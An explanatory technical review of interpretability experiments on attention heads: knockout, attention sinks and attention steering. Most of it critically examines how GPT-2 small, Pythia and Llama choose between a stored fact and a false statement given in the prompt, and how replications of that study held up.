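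They also combined knockout with logit inspection by projecting each attention block's output at the last position onto the vocabulary. For GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the top token of at least one block's output in 68.2% of the prompts. This fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other words. The links therefore affected which answer the attention blocks produced, not just how confident the final prediction was.

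Part of the 60% drop came from blocking the first position in the prompt, where the subject often appears. Blocking that position lowered the probability substantially whatever token was there. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first position always left open, the largest drop for the subject was 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop for the relation words shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks remained, so the conclusion about the order of events still holds, but the original percentages overstate the importance of the subject and relation words.

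Geva and colleagues also zeroed the outputs of whole blocks at the last subject token. Early MLP blocks supplied most of the words related to the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) used the same kind of block knockout on newer models. In Qwen-based models, early attention blocks contributed more at this position than MLP blocks.

### Knockout in vision-language models

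Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and place them in the same sequence as the text. Knockout can therefore show whether information moves from the image tokens to the question tokens, and in which layers.

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied why irrelevant images lead vision-language models to wrong answers. They gave the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about one image, along with five irrelevant images. Naming the right image in the prompt recovered only 18% of the lost accuracy. The model could usually identify which image to use, but the others still interfered with its answers.

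To find the path of the interference, they cut different sets of links in layers 9 to 17. They counted repairs among 2,323 questions that the model got right without the extra images but wrong with them, and damage among 4,118 that it got right with or without them.

| Links cut in layers 9 to 17 | Broken answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens reading from irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |
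| Text tokens reading from irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| Only the answering position reading from irrelevant images | 3% | 2% |
| Image tokens reading from everything before their own image | 10% | 57% |

Reporting both repaired and broken answers matters because any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones, especially on multiple-choice questions that a researcher picked because the model had failed them. Cutting links into the images repaired roughly 230 answers and broke about 2,350. Cutting links from irrelevant images to the text repaired about 1,090 and broke about 200, which is hard to explain as a random reshuffling of answers.

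The 3% for the answering position shows that the interference is mostly indirect. The question's tokens attend to the irrelevant images, and the answering position then attends to those tokens. Cutting only the direct links would have made the irrelevant images appear to have little effect.

Cutting the image-to-text links in all 28 layers repaired 57% of the broken answers, and cutting them in only the nine middle layers achieved about four-fifths of that effect. Cutting them in only the first nine layers repaired between 8% and 33%, depending on the benchmark, and in only the last ten, between 5% and 13%. These percentages shouldn't be added up because the effects overlap, since information blocked in one band of layers may pass in another.

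### Route and content at attention sinks

The strong effect of the first position in Geva and colleagues' experiment resembles an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the attention from many other positions, often regardless of its meaning. Two very different computations can produce a sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no position holds useful information, the head can place its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. Alternatively, the sink may hold a vector that the head copies to many other positions.

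Attention weights look the same in both cases, so Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) edited the route and the content separately in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. They measured how far each edit changed the final states of the image patches in vision transformers.

At sinks with near-zero values, setting the value to exactly zero changed little, and so did replacing it with the sink's value from another image. Replacing it with the value of an ordinary position caused much more disruption, as did removing attention to the sink. Removing attention eliminates the sink's contribution, as zeroing the value does, but it also moves the sink's weight to other positions. The extra disruption must have come from this added weight on positions that had received little attention.

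At the other kind of sink, zeroing the value and removing attention each changed the final states substantially. Inserting the value from another image did much less harm than inserting an ordinary value. So these heads depended on the value vector, which was largely the same for every image.

The same reasoning may explain the results for the first position in GPT-2 XL. When Geva and colleagues let the last position read only from the first token, the attention blocks almost never wrote the answer, yet blocking the first token did considerable harm. Both results would make sense if heads put surplus attention weight on that position because it does no harm there. But Fesser and colleagues' evidence comes from vision models without a causal mask, so this explanation still needs to be tested in language models.

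In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, a heavily attended position can be unnecessary. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, blocked the position that received the most attention in each head of one layer of Stable Diffusion 3 at every step. Across 553 prompts, the score for how well the image matched the text changed by −0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. They had set 0.002 as the smallest change that would matter. Editing the value vectors instead of the attention scores led to the same conclusion.

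Swapping the content that a model attends to can also show what information it reads from there. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour in artificial scenes, reasoning step by step. Accuracy fell if they blocked the image before the model had written down the colours it needed, which shows that the model still needed the image at that point. If they instead replaced the image's stored keys and values with those of a different scene, the answers shifted towards the count in that scene, which shows that the model was reading information about the count. Both edits had smaller effects once the model had written the colours down.

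### Attention steering

Researchers can also use these edits to steer a model rather than explain it. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of a prompt as important. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01, then divides the row by its new sum. If the user marks the first token in the example, the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.990, 0.006, 0.004).

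PASTA changes the attention weights after the softmax and then renormalises them, which is equivalent to shifting the scores before the softmax. Multiplying the weights of the unmarked tokens by 0.01 has the same effect as adding ln 100, or about 4.6, to the scores of the marked tokens. The proportions within each group stay the same.

Steering every attention head made LLaMA-7B perform worse on one of the test tasks than no steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore steered one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks, and kept the heads that ranked highly on all four. Steering 50 to 150 heads usually worked best.

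One of their tasks resembles the iPhone prompt. The prompt contains an old fact and a new one, such as that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player, followed by a question about his profession. Without steering, LLaMA-7B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 58.5% of cases, and putting asterisks around the new fact didn't help. Applying PASTA to the new fact raised this to 98.8%, even when Zhang and colleagues chose the heads using only the other three tasks. In GPT-J, the figure rose from 42.1% to 99.5%.

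Changing attention is therefore enough to reverse the order of two candidates in nearly every case. This doesn't show that the unedited model chooses between them in these heads. Zhang and colleagues selected the heads because steering them worked, and steering a head can change the output even if the head has little influence at its normal weights.

Later methods remove some of the manual work. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024), the model first picks out the key sentence for a question, and a PASTA-style edit then steers attention to it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, address a practical obstacle. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full table of attention weights, so there is nothing for PASTA to edit. Their method, SEKA, changes the key vectors of the marked tokens instead:

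$$k_j' = k_j + g\,P\,k_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + \frac{g\; q_i \cdot (P\,k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $g$ sets the strength and $P$ is a matrix that keeps only certain directions of the key (the full version uses two such matrices). Li and colleagues find these directions by comparing the same words' keys under relevant and irrelevant questions. The edit again shifts the scores, but the size of the shift depends on the query and key, so it varies between marked tokens and may be negative. SEKA added about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA.

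### Rows that don't sum to one

A softmax could not produce the row (2.5, 0.3, 0.2), because its weights sum to 3 instead of 1. Attention scaling changes the relative weights of the positions, but it also makes the head's output larger, and either change could move the margin.

One control is to multiply the entire row by 3. This gives (1.5, 0.9, 0.6), which has the same sum as the scaled row but keeps the original proportions. In the example, the head's contribution would then be 6.3, slightly more than the 6.1 from scaling "Google" alone. The apparent benefit of attending more to "Google" would therefore come entirely from the larger output.

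Another useful control is to repeat the experiment with a score shift, which keeps the row's sum at one. If both edits move the margin in the same direction, the abnormal sum probably didn't cause the change. If they move it in opposite directions, as in the example, the link adds to the margin, but less effectively than the head's other links.

Knockout keeps the attention weights summing to one by strengthening links that the researcher didn't mean to test, so it is natural to compare it with zeroing. If knockout had a large effect and zeroing a small one, the redistributed weight would have caused most of knockout's effect, as at the sinks with near-zero values.

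### States that training never produced

An edited head can output a vector unlike any that later layers received in training, and a changed answer may then show only that the model has broken down. The risk depends on the original weight as well as the scaling factor. Scaling by 5 turns a weight of 0.1 into 0.5, which another prompt might produce, but it turns 0.5 into 2.5, above the maximum possible weight of 1. Raising the factor gradually from 1 helps, because an effect that appears at small factors and grows smoothly is more convincing than one that appears only at an extreme setting.

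Checking what else the edit changed is just as important. Zhang and colleagues discarded results in which the generated text became too repetitive. They also scored format and content separately for answers requested in JSON, a structured data format. On GPT-J, PASTA raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the right content fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Measuring only the format would have missed this decline. Huynh and colleagues' count of damaged answers serves the same purpose.

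A comparison edit shows whether an effect depends on which link was edited. Wu and Summa blocked the same number of randomly chosen positions and found that blocking the sinks changed the images' appearance about six times as much. The sinks therefore had a specific effect on the image, even though blocking them didn't worsen its match with the text. Fesser and colleagues zeroed the value of a non-sink position as their comparison.

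Replacement values from real inputs are also safer than zeros. The value vector of a sink in another photograph could occur in the head's normal input, although combining it with the current photograph is still artificial.

Finally, the edit has to be checked, because a programming error that leaves the weights unchanged looks the same as a link that doesn't matter. Wu and Summa measured the attention weights again after their edit and confirmed that the share going to the sink in layer 12 had fallen from 9.47% to below 0.001%.

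### Information that has already moved

A knockout at layer 10 doesn't undo the attention in layers 1 to 9. If those layers have already moved information from "Google" to the second "iPhone", the final "by" can still get it from there after a researcher cuts the direct link from "by" to "Google". Later components may also compensate for part of the loss. A knockout that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

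Geva and colleagues blocked windows of layers to reduce this problem. They varied the width from 1 to 21 layers and found the same two peaks at every setting except a single-layer window in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation words had no visible effect. Wider windows leave the information fewer ways around the block, but they also disturb the model more and locate the effect less precisely.

The problem is greater for shortcuts that edit only one layer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each step of a model's written reasoning influences later steps. Its main method deletes a step and runs the model again. An exploratory version that needs less compute sets the attention weights on that step to zero in one transformer block and passes the result through a short approximation of the remaining network. The states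 entering this block come from the original run, so other positions may already contain the information the edit is meant to remove.

A more direct control is to block attention to the image separately for different groups of tokens, as Osaka and colleagues did for the question's tokens and the answer's tokens. When the model answered immediately, blocking the answer's tokens had no visible effect on accuracy. Blocking the question's tokens lowered accuracy, provided the block began early enough in the network. The model had already drawn the necessary information from the image while processing the question, so blocking only the answer's tokens might have suggested that it hardly used the image.

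Each comparison also needs a matching baseline. When Osaka and colleagues cut off the answer's tokens from the image with the question's tokens already cut off, they measured the loss against runs in which only the question's tokens were cut off, so that they didn't count damage from the first cut as an effect of the second. They also gave the model the same opening text for its answer in both conditions. The model's later sensitivity to losing the image still depended on whether the question's tokens could attend to the image, because the stored states for the same words were different.

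## A known fact against a false statement in the prompt

Ortu and colleagues built the iPhone prompt and thousands like it from CounterFact, a public dataset of almost 22,000 prompts, each with a true continuation and a plausible false one. For "Wallmerod, a town in", the true continuation is "Germany" and the false one is "Belgium". The true continuation ("Apple" in the iPhone prompt) is the factual token, and the false one ("Google") is the counterfactual token.

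The experiments used only facts whose answers are a single token, so that one logit represents each candidate. The model also had to complete each sentence correctly when the prompt didn't include the false statement.

They drew 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads and 4,096 numbers per state. The second filter didn't work as intended for GPT-2 small. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 plain sentences.

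### How often the models repeat the false answer

GPT-2 small gave the counterfactual token a higher probability than the factual one in about 96% of the prompts. (One sentence in the paper says the factual token dominated in 96% of cases, but all the other results show that this is a mistake.) Pythia 6.9B gave the factual token the higher probability in about 30% of the prompts.

Pythia 6.9B and all four sizes of GPT-2 gave the factual answer more often when the two candidate answers were more similar. Ortu and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine similarity between the answers' vectors in Word2Vec, an older model that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. They sorted the prompts by this measure, divided them into ten groups of 1,000, and counted the factual answers in each group. In the most similar group, Pythia gave the factual answer almost 45% of the time.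 When the candidates were dissimilar, the larger models gave more factual answers than the smaller ones.

Ortu and colleagues describe the factual answers as confusion because they think a model told to "redefine" something should repeat the new statement. Someone who wants true answers would call the same behaviour an improvement.

The groups also contain different facts, so something other than similarity, such as word frequency, may cause the trend. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested prompts that give a country a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. Their 62,992 prompts paired each of 248 countries with every other capital. Pythia 1.4B gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and also when the false city was common. If similar pairs in CounterFact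 tend to contain common words, frequency could explain part of the similarity effect. A cleaner test would keep "iPhone was developed by" fixed and change only the false company.

### Layers and positions

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and position of GPT-2 small and averaged the two candidates' logits over the prompts. At the last position, both logits rose from layer to layer, from below 1 to around 15. They were close at first, but after the fifth layer the counterfactual token's logit was higher, and the gap kept growing.

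They used TransformerLens, which then centred logits by default, so the 15 is probably relative to the average token.

The factual token's high final logit shows that the model usually has "Apple" as a strong candidate even when it answers "Google". It's less clear how much of that logit comes from recalling the fact, because any technology company is a more likely continuation of "iPhone was developed by" than most of the vocabulary. Tracking a third company that is neither the correct answer nor mentioned in the prompt would separate the general effect of the sentence from knowledge about the iPhone.

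In the early layers, the factual token's logit was highest at the subject. The first MLP block raised it from 0.38 to 0.74 at the subject's first mention and from 0.90 to 1.93 where the subject is repeated. Ortu and colleagues take this as support for the view that early MLP blocks add a subject's attributes at the subject's position.

That support is weak, because the logit lens is least reliable in the first layers. Many subjects also contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so a high logit for "Microsoft" at that subject doesn't require recall. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, counted such subjects in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts.

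The counterfactual token's logit was highest at the attribute position in the early layers, though this may only reflect the input token. The token ranked among the top 20 of about 50,000 at that position through the first five layers, and between 20th and 70th in the last part of the network. "Google" can therefore still be read out at its own position. Whether that information is copied to the last position depends on the attention heads.

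### Attention blocks and MLP blocks

To find what opens the gap at the last position, Ortu and colleagues split the margin by block.

Blocks in layers 0 to 4 contributed almost nothing. From layer 5 onwards, the attention blocks nearly always contributed more than the MLP blocks, though the amounts varied widely between prompts. When Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the measurement, the attention blocks peaked at about 1.3 in layers 7 and 9, and no MLP block exceeded about 0.7. The attention block in the last layer contributed in the opposite direction, at about −0.8.

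These figures measure only direct effects, so they don't count an early MLP block's contribution when it adds information at "iPhone" that an attention head later moves to the final "by". The comparison shows that attention blocks directly contribute most of the difference between the candidates, but not that they store the facts.

### Six heads that read from the false answer

Ortu and colleagues then measured the direct contribution of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A few heads accounted for much of the total.

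| Heads | Answer they favour | Size of their contribution |
|---|---|---|
| L7H2 and L7H10 | Counterfactual | Together, 75% of layer 7's positive contribution |
| L9H6 and L9H9 | Counterfactual | Together, 65% of layer 9's contribution |
| L10H0 and L10H10 | Counterfactual | Among the strongest; no percentage given |
| L10H7 | Factual | 33% of the negative contribution in the whole network |
| L11H10 | Factual | 37% of the negative contribution in the whole network |

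The last two rows together make up 70% of the contributions that move the margin towards the factual token, not 70% of the margin itself. The margin is positive on most prompts because the heads and MLP blocks favouring "Google" outweigh those favouring "Apple".

L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 are also the name movers in the name-completion circuit, and L10H7 and L11H10 are its negative heads. GPT-2 small seems to use the same heads to repeat a name and to repeat a false statement, which suggests a general copying mechanism that doesn't treat facts differently.

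Ortu and colleagues plotted the attention from the last position for six of these heads (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0, L10H10, L10H7 and L11H10). All six attend strongly to the attribute position. This is expected for the four heads that favour "Google", since a head has to attend to a word to copy it.

The other two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, read from "Google" rather than "iPhone" and lower the logit for "Google". They change it by −1.13 and −1.05 respectively, the two lowest values of any head in the network. Their logits for the factual token, "Apple", are below the average in their layers, so the margin moves towards "Apple" because the logit for "Google" falls.

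L11H10's suppression of "Google" also explains the −0.8 in the last attention block, which contains that head. Ortu and colleagues first suggest that late layers may be moving factual information to the last position, but the suppression can produce the negative value without any such movement. They connect the value to the suppression when they discuss the individual heads.

Ortu and colleagues suggest that the model supports the fact indirectly because lowering the false answer may be easier to learn than raising the true one. Copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues found in L10H7, is a simpler explanation because it requires no information about which answer is true. When Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the first sentence instead, strengthening the same heads made the model less likely to give that answer.

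Ortu and colleagues' conclusion that suppression contributes most to the factual prediction holds only for the margin between the two answers' logits. A component that raised the logits of "Apple" and "Google" by 5 each would add nothing to the margin, even if neither answer would be likely without it. Suppression can explain how "Apple" overtakes "Google" on some prompts, but not why "Apple" was the next most likely answer.

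### Scaling two attention weights

Ortu and colleagues tested whether L10H7 and L11H10 favour the fact by reading from "Google". They multiplied both heads' attention weights from the last position to the attribute position by a factor $\alpha$, and did the same for three Pythia heads that favour the factual token. Of the factors they tried (2, 5, 10 and 100), 5 produced factual answers most often in both models.

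| Model | Heads edited | Factual answers before | Factual answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L10H7, L11H10 | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 | 30% | 50% |

Ortu and colleagues stress how few attention weights they changed. In GPT-2 small, they changed 2 of 33,264 (144 heads times the 231 permitted pairs of positions in a 21-token prompt). In Pythia, they changed 3 of 270,848.

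These ratios make the edit look smaller than it is. Most attention weights feed positions other than the last one, and the earlier search had already picked out the two heads with the largest negative contributions. Multiplying by 5 is also a strong intervention, since any weight above 0.2 ends up above 1, and the scale of the paper's attention plot runs up to 0.4.

Campregher and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 edit on the same 10,000 prompts and reported the result for each factor:

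| Factor $\alpha$ | Prompts with a factual answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (no edit) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

The gradual rise in factual answers is stronger evidence than the result at a factor of 5 alone. Factual answers already more than triple at a factor of 2, which raises a weight of 0.4 to 0.8, a value the head could produce on some other prompt. At a factor of 100, the two heads write vectors so large that they outweigh the rest of the state, and the model mostly outputs words other than the two candidates.

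Ortu and colleagues also report that jointly ablating the two heads lowers the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, but they don't specify what they removed. Campregher and colleagues got the same share, 65 out of 10,000, when they set the two attention weights to zero (see the table). The ablation was therefore probably the same edit, which leaves the heads free to read from every other position.

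At their normal strength, the two links have a modest effect. Setting them to zero changes the share of factual answers by only 3.5 percentage points, because the false answer usually leads with or without them. However, it removes most of the few factual answers that GPT-2 does give. The jump to 50% comes from running the links at five times their normal strength, so it doesn't measure their effect in an ordinary run.

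### Estimating the direct effect

Ortu and colleagues don't report how far the edit moved the logits, but a rough estimate is possible. A factor of 5 adds four times a link's normal contribution. If each head's effect on "Google" comes entirely from the attribute position, the changes are

$$\text{L10H7: } 4 \times (-1.13) \approx -4.5, \qquad \text{L11H10: } 4 \times (-1.05) = -4.2$$

Together, the edits would lower the logit of "Google" by about 8.7. On a prompt where "Google" starts 5 ahead of "Apple", it would end 3.7 behind. The odds would go from about 148 to 1 in favour of "Google" to about 41 to 1 against it.

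The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Other positions contribute nothing.** If they supplied −0.2 of L10H7's −1.13, the link itself would supply −0.93 and scaling it would add only −3.7.
- **The reported values are on the scale of the final logits.** The published formula multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix and includes no division by the final standard deviation $\sigma$. If the software didn't divide by it either, the numbers need rescaling.
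- **The edit leaves $\sigma$ unchanged.** Adding two long vectors will usually increase it.
- **Later components don't react.** L11H10 also suppresses copying, so it should attend less to "Google" once L10H7 has lowered that word's score. The edit would then multiply a smaller weight by 5.
- **The logit of "Apple" stays the same.** Any change in it would also change the margin.

The counts from Campregher and colleagues suggest that the estimate is too large. By the same arithmetic, raising the factor from 5 to 10 should lower the logit of "Google" by another 10.9, enough to reverse almost any remaining lead, but the change produced only 242 more factual answers.

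A rough calculation from the results at lower factors supports the same conclusion. It assumes that the margins on the 10,000 prompts follow a bell curve and that each increase of 1 in $\alpha$ shifts them all by the same amount. Extrapolating from the counts at factors of 0, 1 and 2 then gives factual answers on about 85% of prompts at a factor of 5, but the actual figure was 50%.

Part of the shortfall may come from normalisation and L11H10's reaction, and part probably comes from third candidates. Once "Google" has fallen far enough, the model outputs the next-ranked token, which may not be "Apple". The estimate is therefore useful for the direction of the edit's effect and for small changes in the weights, but not for the size of the effect at a factor of 5.

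### What the edits tested

Strengthening the links from the last position to the attribute position in L10H7 and L11H10 produced more factual answers, and removing them produced fewer, as expected from the readings. These edits support the specific claim that the links push the answer towards the fact.

The other findings about GPT-2's internal states rest on logit inspection: the layer at which the margin opens, the larger contribution of the attention blocks, and the early traces of the two answers at the subject and attribute positions. The evidence about the copying heads, which favour "Google", also rests on logit inspection, because Ortu and colleagues report no edits to them. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues, 2025), a later replication, found that combining suppression of the copying heads with strengthening of the heads that favour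 the fact increased factual accuracy further. The replication thus adds evidence from editing the copying heads, which the original study lacked.

Even the claim that L10H7 and L11H10 work by lowering "Google" comes from logit inspection. The attention edits were scored only by counting which answer had the higher logit, and a head that raised "Apple" would have changed that count in the same direction. Reporting each answer's logit before and after the edit would have distinguished the two possibilities.

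The results also differ from those of an earlier editing experiment. Yu and colleagues looked for heads in Pythia 1.4B that favoured either the true capital or the false one, and scaled the value vectors of one head at a time. They chose the heads and scaling factors on 200 prompts, then applied them to the full set. Their method scales everything a head writes, whereas Ortu and colleagues scaled only what a head reads from one position. Multiplying the output of L15H7, which favoured the true capital, by −0.7 made the model give the false capital 88% of the time and the true one 4%.

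Moving the model towards the true answer was harder. Campregher and colleagues note that strengthening the heads that favour the true capital never raised that answer's share above 20%. Ortu and colleagues had more success and suggest three possible reasons: they covered a wider range of topics, which let them pick fewer and more specialised heads; they worded their prompts differently; and they made a more narrowly targeted edit. They didn't run an experiment to separate these explanations.

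They also did not report the same edit on other heads, so the jump to 50% might have meant only that multiplying the attention weights of any heads by 5 disrupts copying. Campregher and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-2 small by scaling four random selections of heads in layers 10 and 11. The model still gave mostly counterfactual answers at factors up to 10, and at higher factors it sometimes produced words that were neither candidate. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the result at a factor of 5.

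The comparison is still lenient, because a randomly chosen head may put almost no weight on the attribute position, and raising a weight from 0.01 to 0.05 adds far less to the stream than raising one from 0.3 to 1.5. A stricter test would use heads that already read strongly from "Google", such as L10H0 and L10H10, which are in the same layer as L10H7. If the readings are right, scaling their links should make the model repeat the false answer even more often.

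## Whether the located heads hold for other prompts, topics and models

L10H7 and L11H10 push GPT-2 small towards the true answer on prompts of one form, drawn from one dataset. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then varied the wording, the topic and the model. They call multiplying an attention weight by 5 "ablation", which usually means removal, and in places they describe the two GPT-2 heads as favouring the false answer. But their tables show the same result as the original study, that strengthening these heads' attention to the false answer produces more true answers.

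### What the replication confirmed and corrected

Only about half of the original GPT-2 prompts met the condition that the model can recall the fact, compared with 9,137 of 10,000 for Pythia 6.9B. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and selected a new set for each model from the pool. They kept a prompt only if the model ranked the true answer first without the false statement and one of the two candidate answers first with it. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia.

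The main findings held. The gap between the candidates still opened in the later layers, attention blocks contributed more to it than MLP blocks, and a few heads that read from the attribute position accounted for much of it. The edit also worked about as well as before, raising factual answers in GPT-2 small from 5% to 46%, compared with 4% to 50% in the original study. The effect therefore didn't depend on the prompts that should have been excluded.

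The claim that early layers hold the fact at the subject's position generalized less well. The pattern reappeared in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia the factual token's logit was notably low at the subject. It was highest at the words of the first relation, such as "was developed by", and especially at the last of them. A next-token predictor would be expected to behave this way, because the text up to the first "by" is only "Redefine: iPhone was developed by", so the model should predict "Apple".

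### Subjects that contain the answer

To find out why the subject mattered in GPT-2, Dotsinski and colleagues used an Nvidia classifier to sort the original 10,000 prompts into 26 topics. Two topics, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", made up more than half the set. Nearly all of their prompts ask which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Nintendo DS Lite". Prompts in "Arts and Entertainment" tend to ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, which the subject doesn't reveal. In that topic, neither candidate had a high logit at the subject's position.

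Suppose a prompt says that Toyota makes the Honda Aviator, and the model must then complete the same sentence. A model with no stored facts about scooters could still answer "Honda" by copying it from the product's name. It would also pass the test for having stored the fact, because the name appears in the plain sentence too. On such prompts, the competition may be between two copied words rather than between memory and copying.

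Some evidence suggests that models copy a true answer when the prompt contains one. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with a country's true capital and another with a false one. The model gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. They blocked attention links and found that the model copied the capital from the true sentence instead of retrieving it from the country's name.

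The leak would also explain where the edit works, because if the edit lowers one copied word, another copied word has a good chance of winning. After the edit, GPT-2 small gave mostly true answers in only three topics: the two large ones and "Internet and Telecom". In every other topic, the false answer still won on most prompts. The overall figure of 50% therefore depends heavily on product names.

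Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the important heads change with the topic. Slightly different heads ranked highest in the less common topics, but the weaker result there doesn't require different heads. The false answer had higher logits throughout the network in those topics, so the same heads could have reduced its lead by the same amount and still left it ahead. The topics also differ in the relation they ask about and in how obscure the facts are. Comparing subjects that contain the answer with subjects that don't, within one topic, would separate the effect of the leak from these other differences.

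A test on a second dataset, MQuAKE, was too small to settle whether the located heads hold for other prompts. Of 8,346 prompts, GPT-2 small completed only about 500 correctly without the false statement, and 228 remained after filtering. The edit had little effect in most topics, but in "Computers and Electronics" it raised the number of true answers from 2 to 8 out of 9.

### Replacing the word "Redefine"

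Dotsinski and colleagues expected the opening word of the prompt to make no difference, because copying requires only that the sentence repeats. They replaced "Redefine" with five alternatives in the GPT-2 prompts and applied the same edit each time. The last column of the table was calculated separately, using their percentages.

| Opening word | Factual answers before | Factual answers after | Estimated shift, in standard deviations |
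|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% | 1.5 |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.5 |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.2% | 1.5 |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% | 1.5 |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% | 1.4 |
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% | 1.6 |

"Fact Check" made the model more likely to repeat the false statement than "Redefine" did. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Review" and "Fact Check" often open the headlines of articles that support a claim, while "Assess" and "Validate" signal doubt. This explanation is plausible for a model trained only to continue web text, but they proposed it after seeing the results for just six words.

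Contrary to their inference that the edit's effectiveness depends largely on the opening word, the heads seem to have about the same effect on the margins for each word. The last column gives the estimated shift in the margins, on the assumption that the margins on the different prompts follow a bell curve with the same spread for each word. The share of factual answers then shows how far the centre of the curve lies from zero, and the change in that share shows how far the edit moved it. This shift is almost the same for all six words, so the final percentages seem to differ mainly because the average margin before the edit differs from word to word.

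### Asking a question instead

The original prompt makes copying especially easy because it repeats all the words that came before the false answer. Induction heads, which Ortu and colleagues hold responsible for copying, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the token that followed it. To remove this cue, Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question:

> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:

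They again kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement and answered with one of the two candidates when the statement was included. This left 4,329 prompts for GPT-2 small, and they scaled the same two links by 5 on these prompts.

| Top token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2,158 (49.8%) | 2,751 (63.5%) |
| False answer | 2,171 (50.2%) | 175 (4.0%) |
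| Any other token | 0 | 1,403 (32.4%) |

The question format alone brought true answers to about 50%, roughly what the edit achieves on the original prompts, though the two sets don't contain exactly the same facts. The format lowered the false answer's final logit by about 20% in GPT-2 small and by less than 10% in the larger Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, the smaller drop was still enough to put the true answer ahead on average.

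The paper reports that 94% of answers were factual after the edit. This is 2,751 of the 2,926 prompts that received one of the two candidates, and it leaves out the 1,403 prompts on which a third token ranked first. As a share of all prompts, factual answers rose by 14 percentage points rather than 44. Leaving out third answers makes little difference in the original format, where only 199 of the 6,098 prompts received one after the edit. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a study of how models handle text and images that contradict their knowledge, avoids the problem by plotting "neither" answers separately from the preference between the two candidates.

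False answers fell by 1,996, but true answers rose by only 593, so most of the prompts that stopped producing "Google" produced some other word rather than "Apple". This fits L10H7 and L11H10 lowering the logit of "Google", so that the model outputs the next-best token. If the heads worked by raising the logit of "Apple", most of those prompts should have switched to "Apple". Dotsinski and colleagues take this as support for suppression.

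Suppression is also limited as a way of recovering facts. GPT-2 small answered all of these questions correctly without the false statement, so if the edit simply undid the statement's influence, the true answer should have returned to first place almost every time. Perhaps the false statement also weakens recall, or the edited heads lower both the true and false answers, since both are often company names.

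Part of the damage may come from the strength of the edit. Ortu and colleagues chose the factor of 5 for prompts on which the false answer usually has a large lead. In the question format the candidates start almost level, so a smaller factor might have put the true answer ahead without making the model predict other words so often.

### Two explanations for Llama 3.1 8B

The method transferred poorly to Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. On 13,120 prompts, the logit lens showed almost nothing for either candidate in the first 15 layers. About half of each candidate's final logit appeared only in the last layer. One head, L27H20, contributed strongly to the false answer, but the contributions to the true answer were small and spread over many heads.

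Dotsinski and colleagues switched off L27H20 and, separately, multiplied the attention weights of L28H15 and L31H14 by 5. Both edits had only a mild effect, raising factual answers from 15% to 22%. The researchers suggest that the choice between answers may depend on more heads in Llama, so that editing one or two changes little, or that a few decisive heads may exist but logit inspection fails to find them.

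The logit lens's trouble with early layers can't fully explain the missing heads, because direct attribution measures every head's output on the scale of the final state. But direct attribution does miss heads that act through later blocks. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest trying a tuned lens, which might capture some of these indirect effects because its matrix includes the typical effect of later layers. A more direct test is to change each head's output, run the rest of the model, and see which heads change the answer.

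### Choosing heads by their effect on the answer

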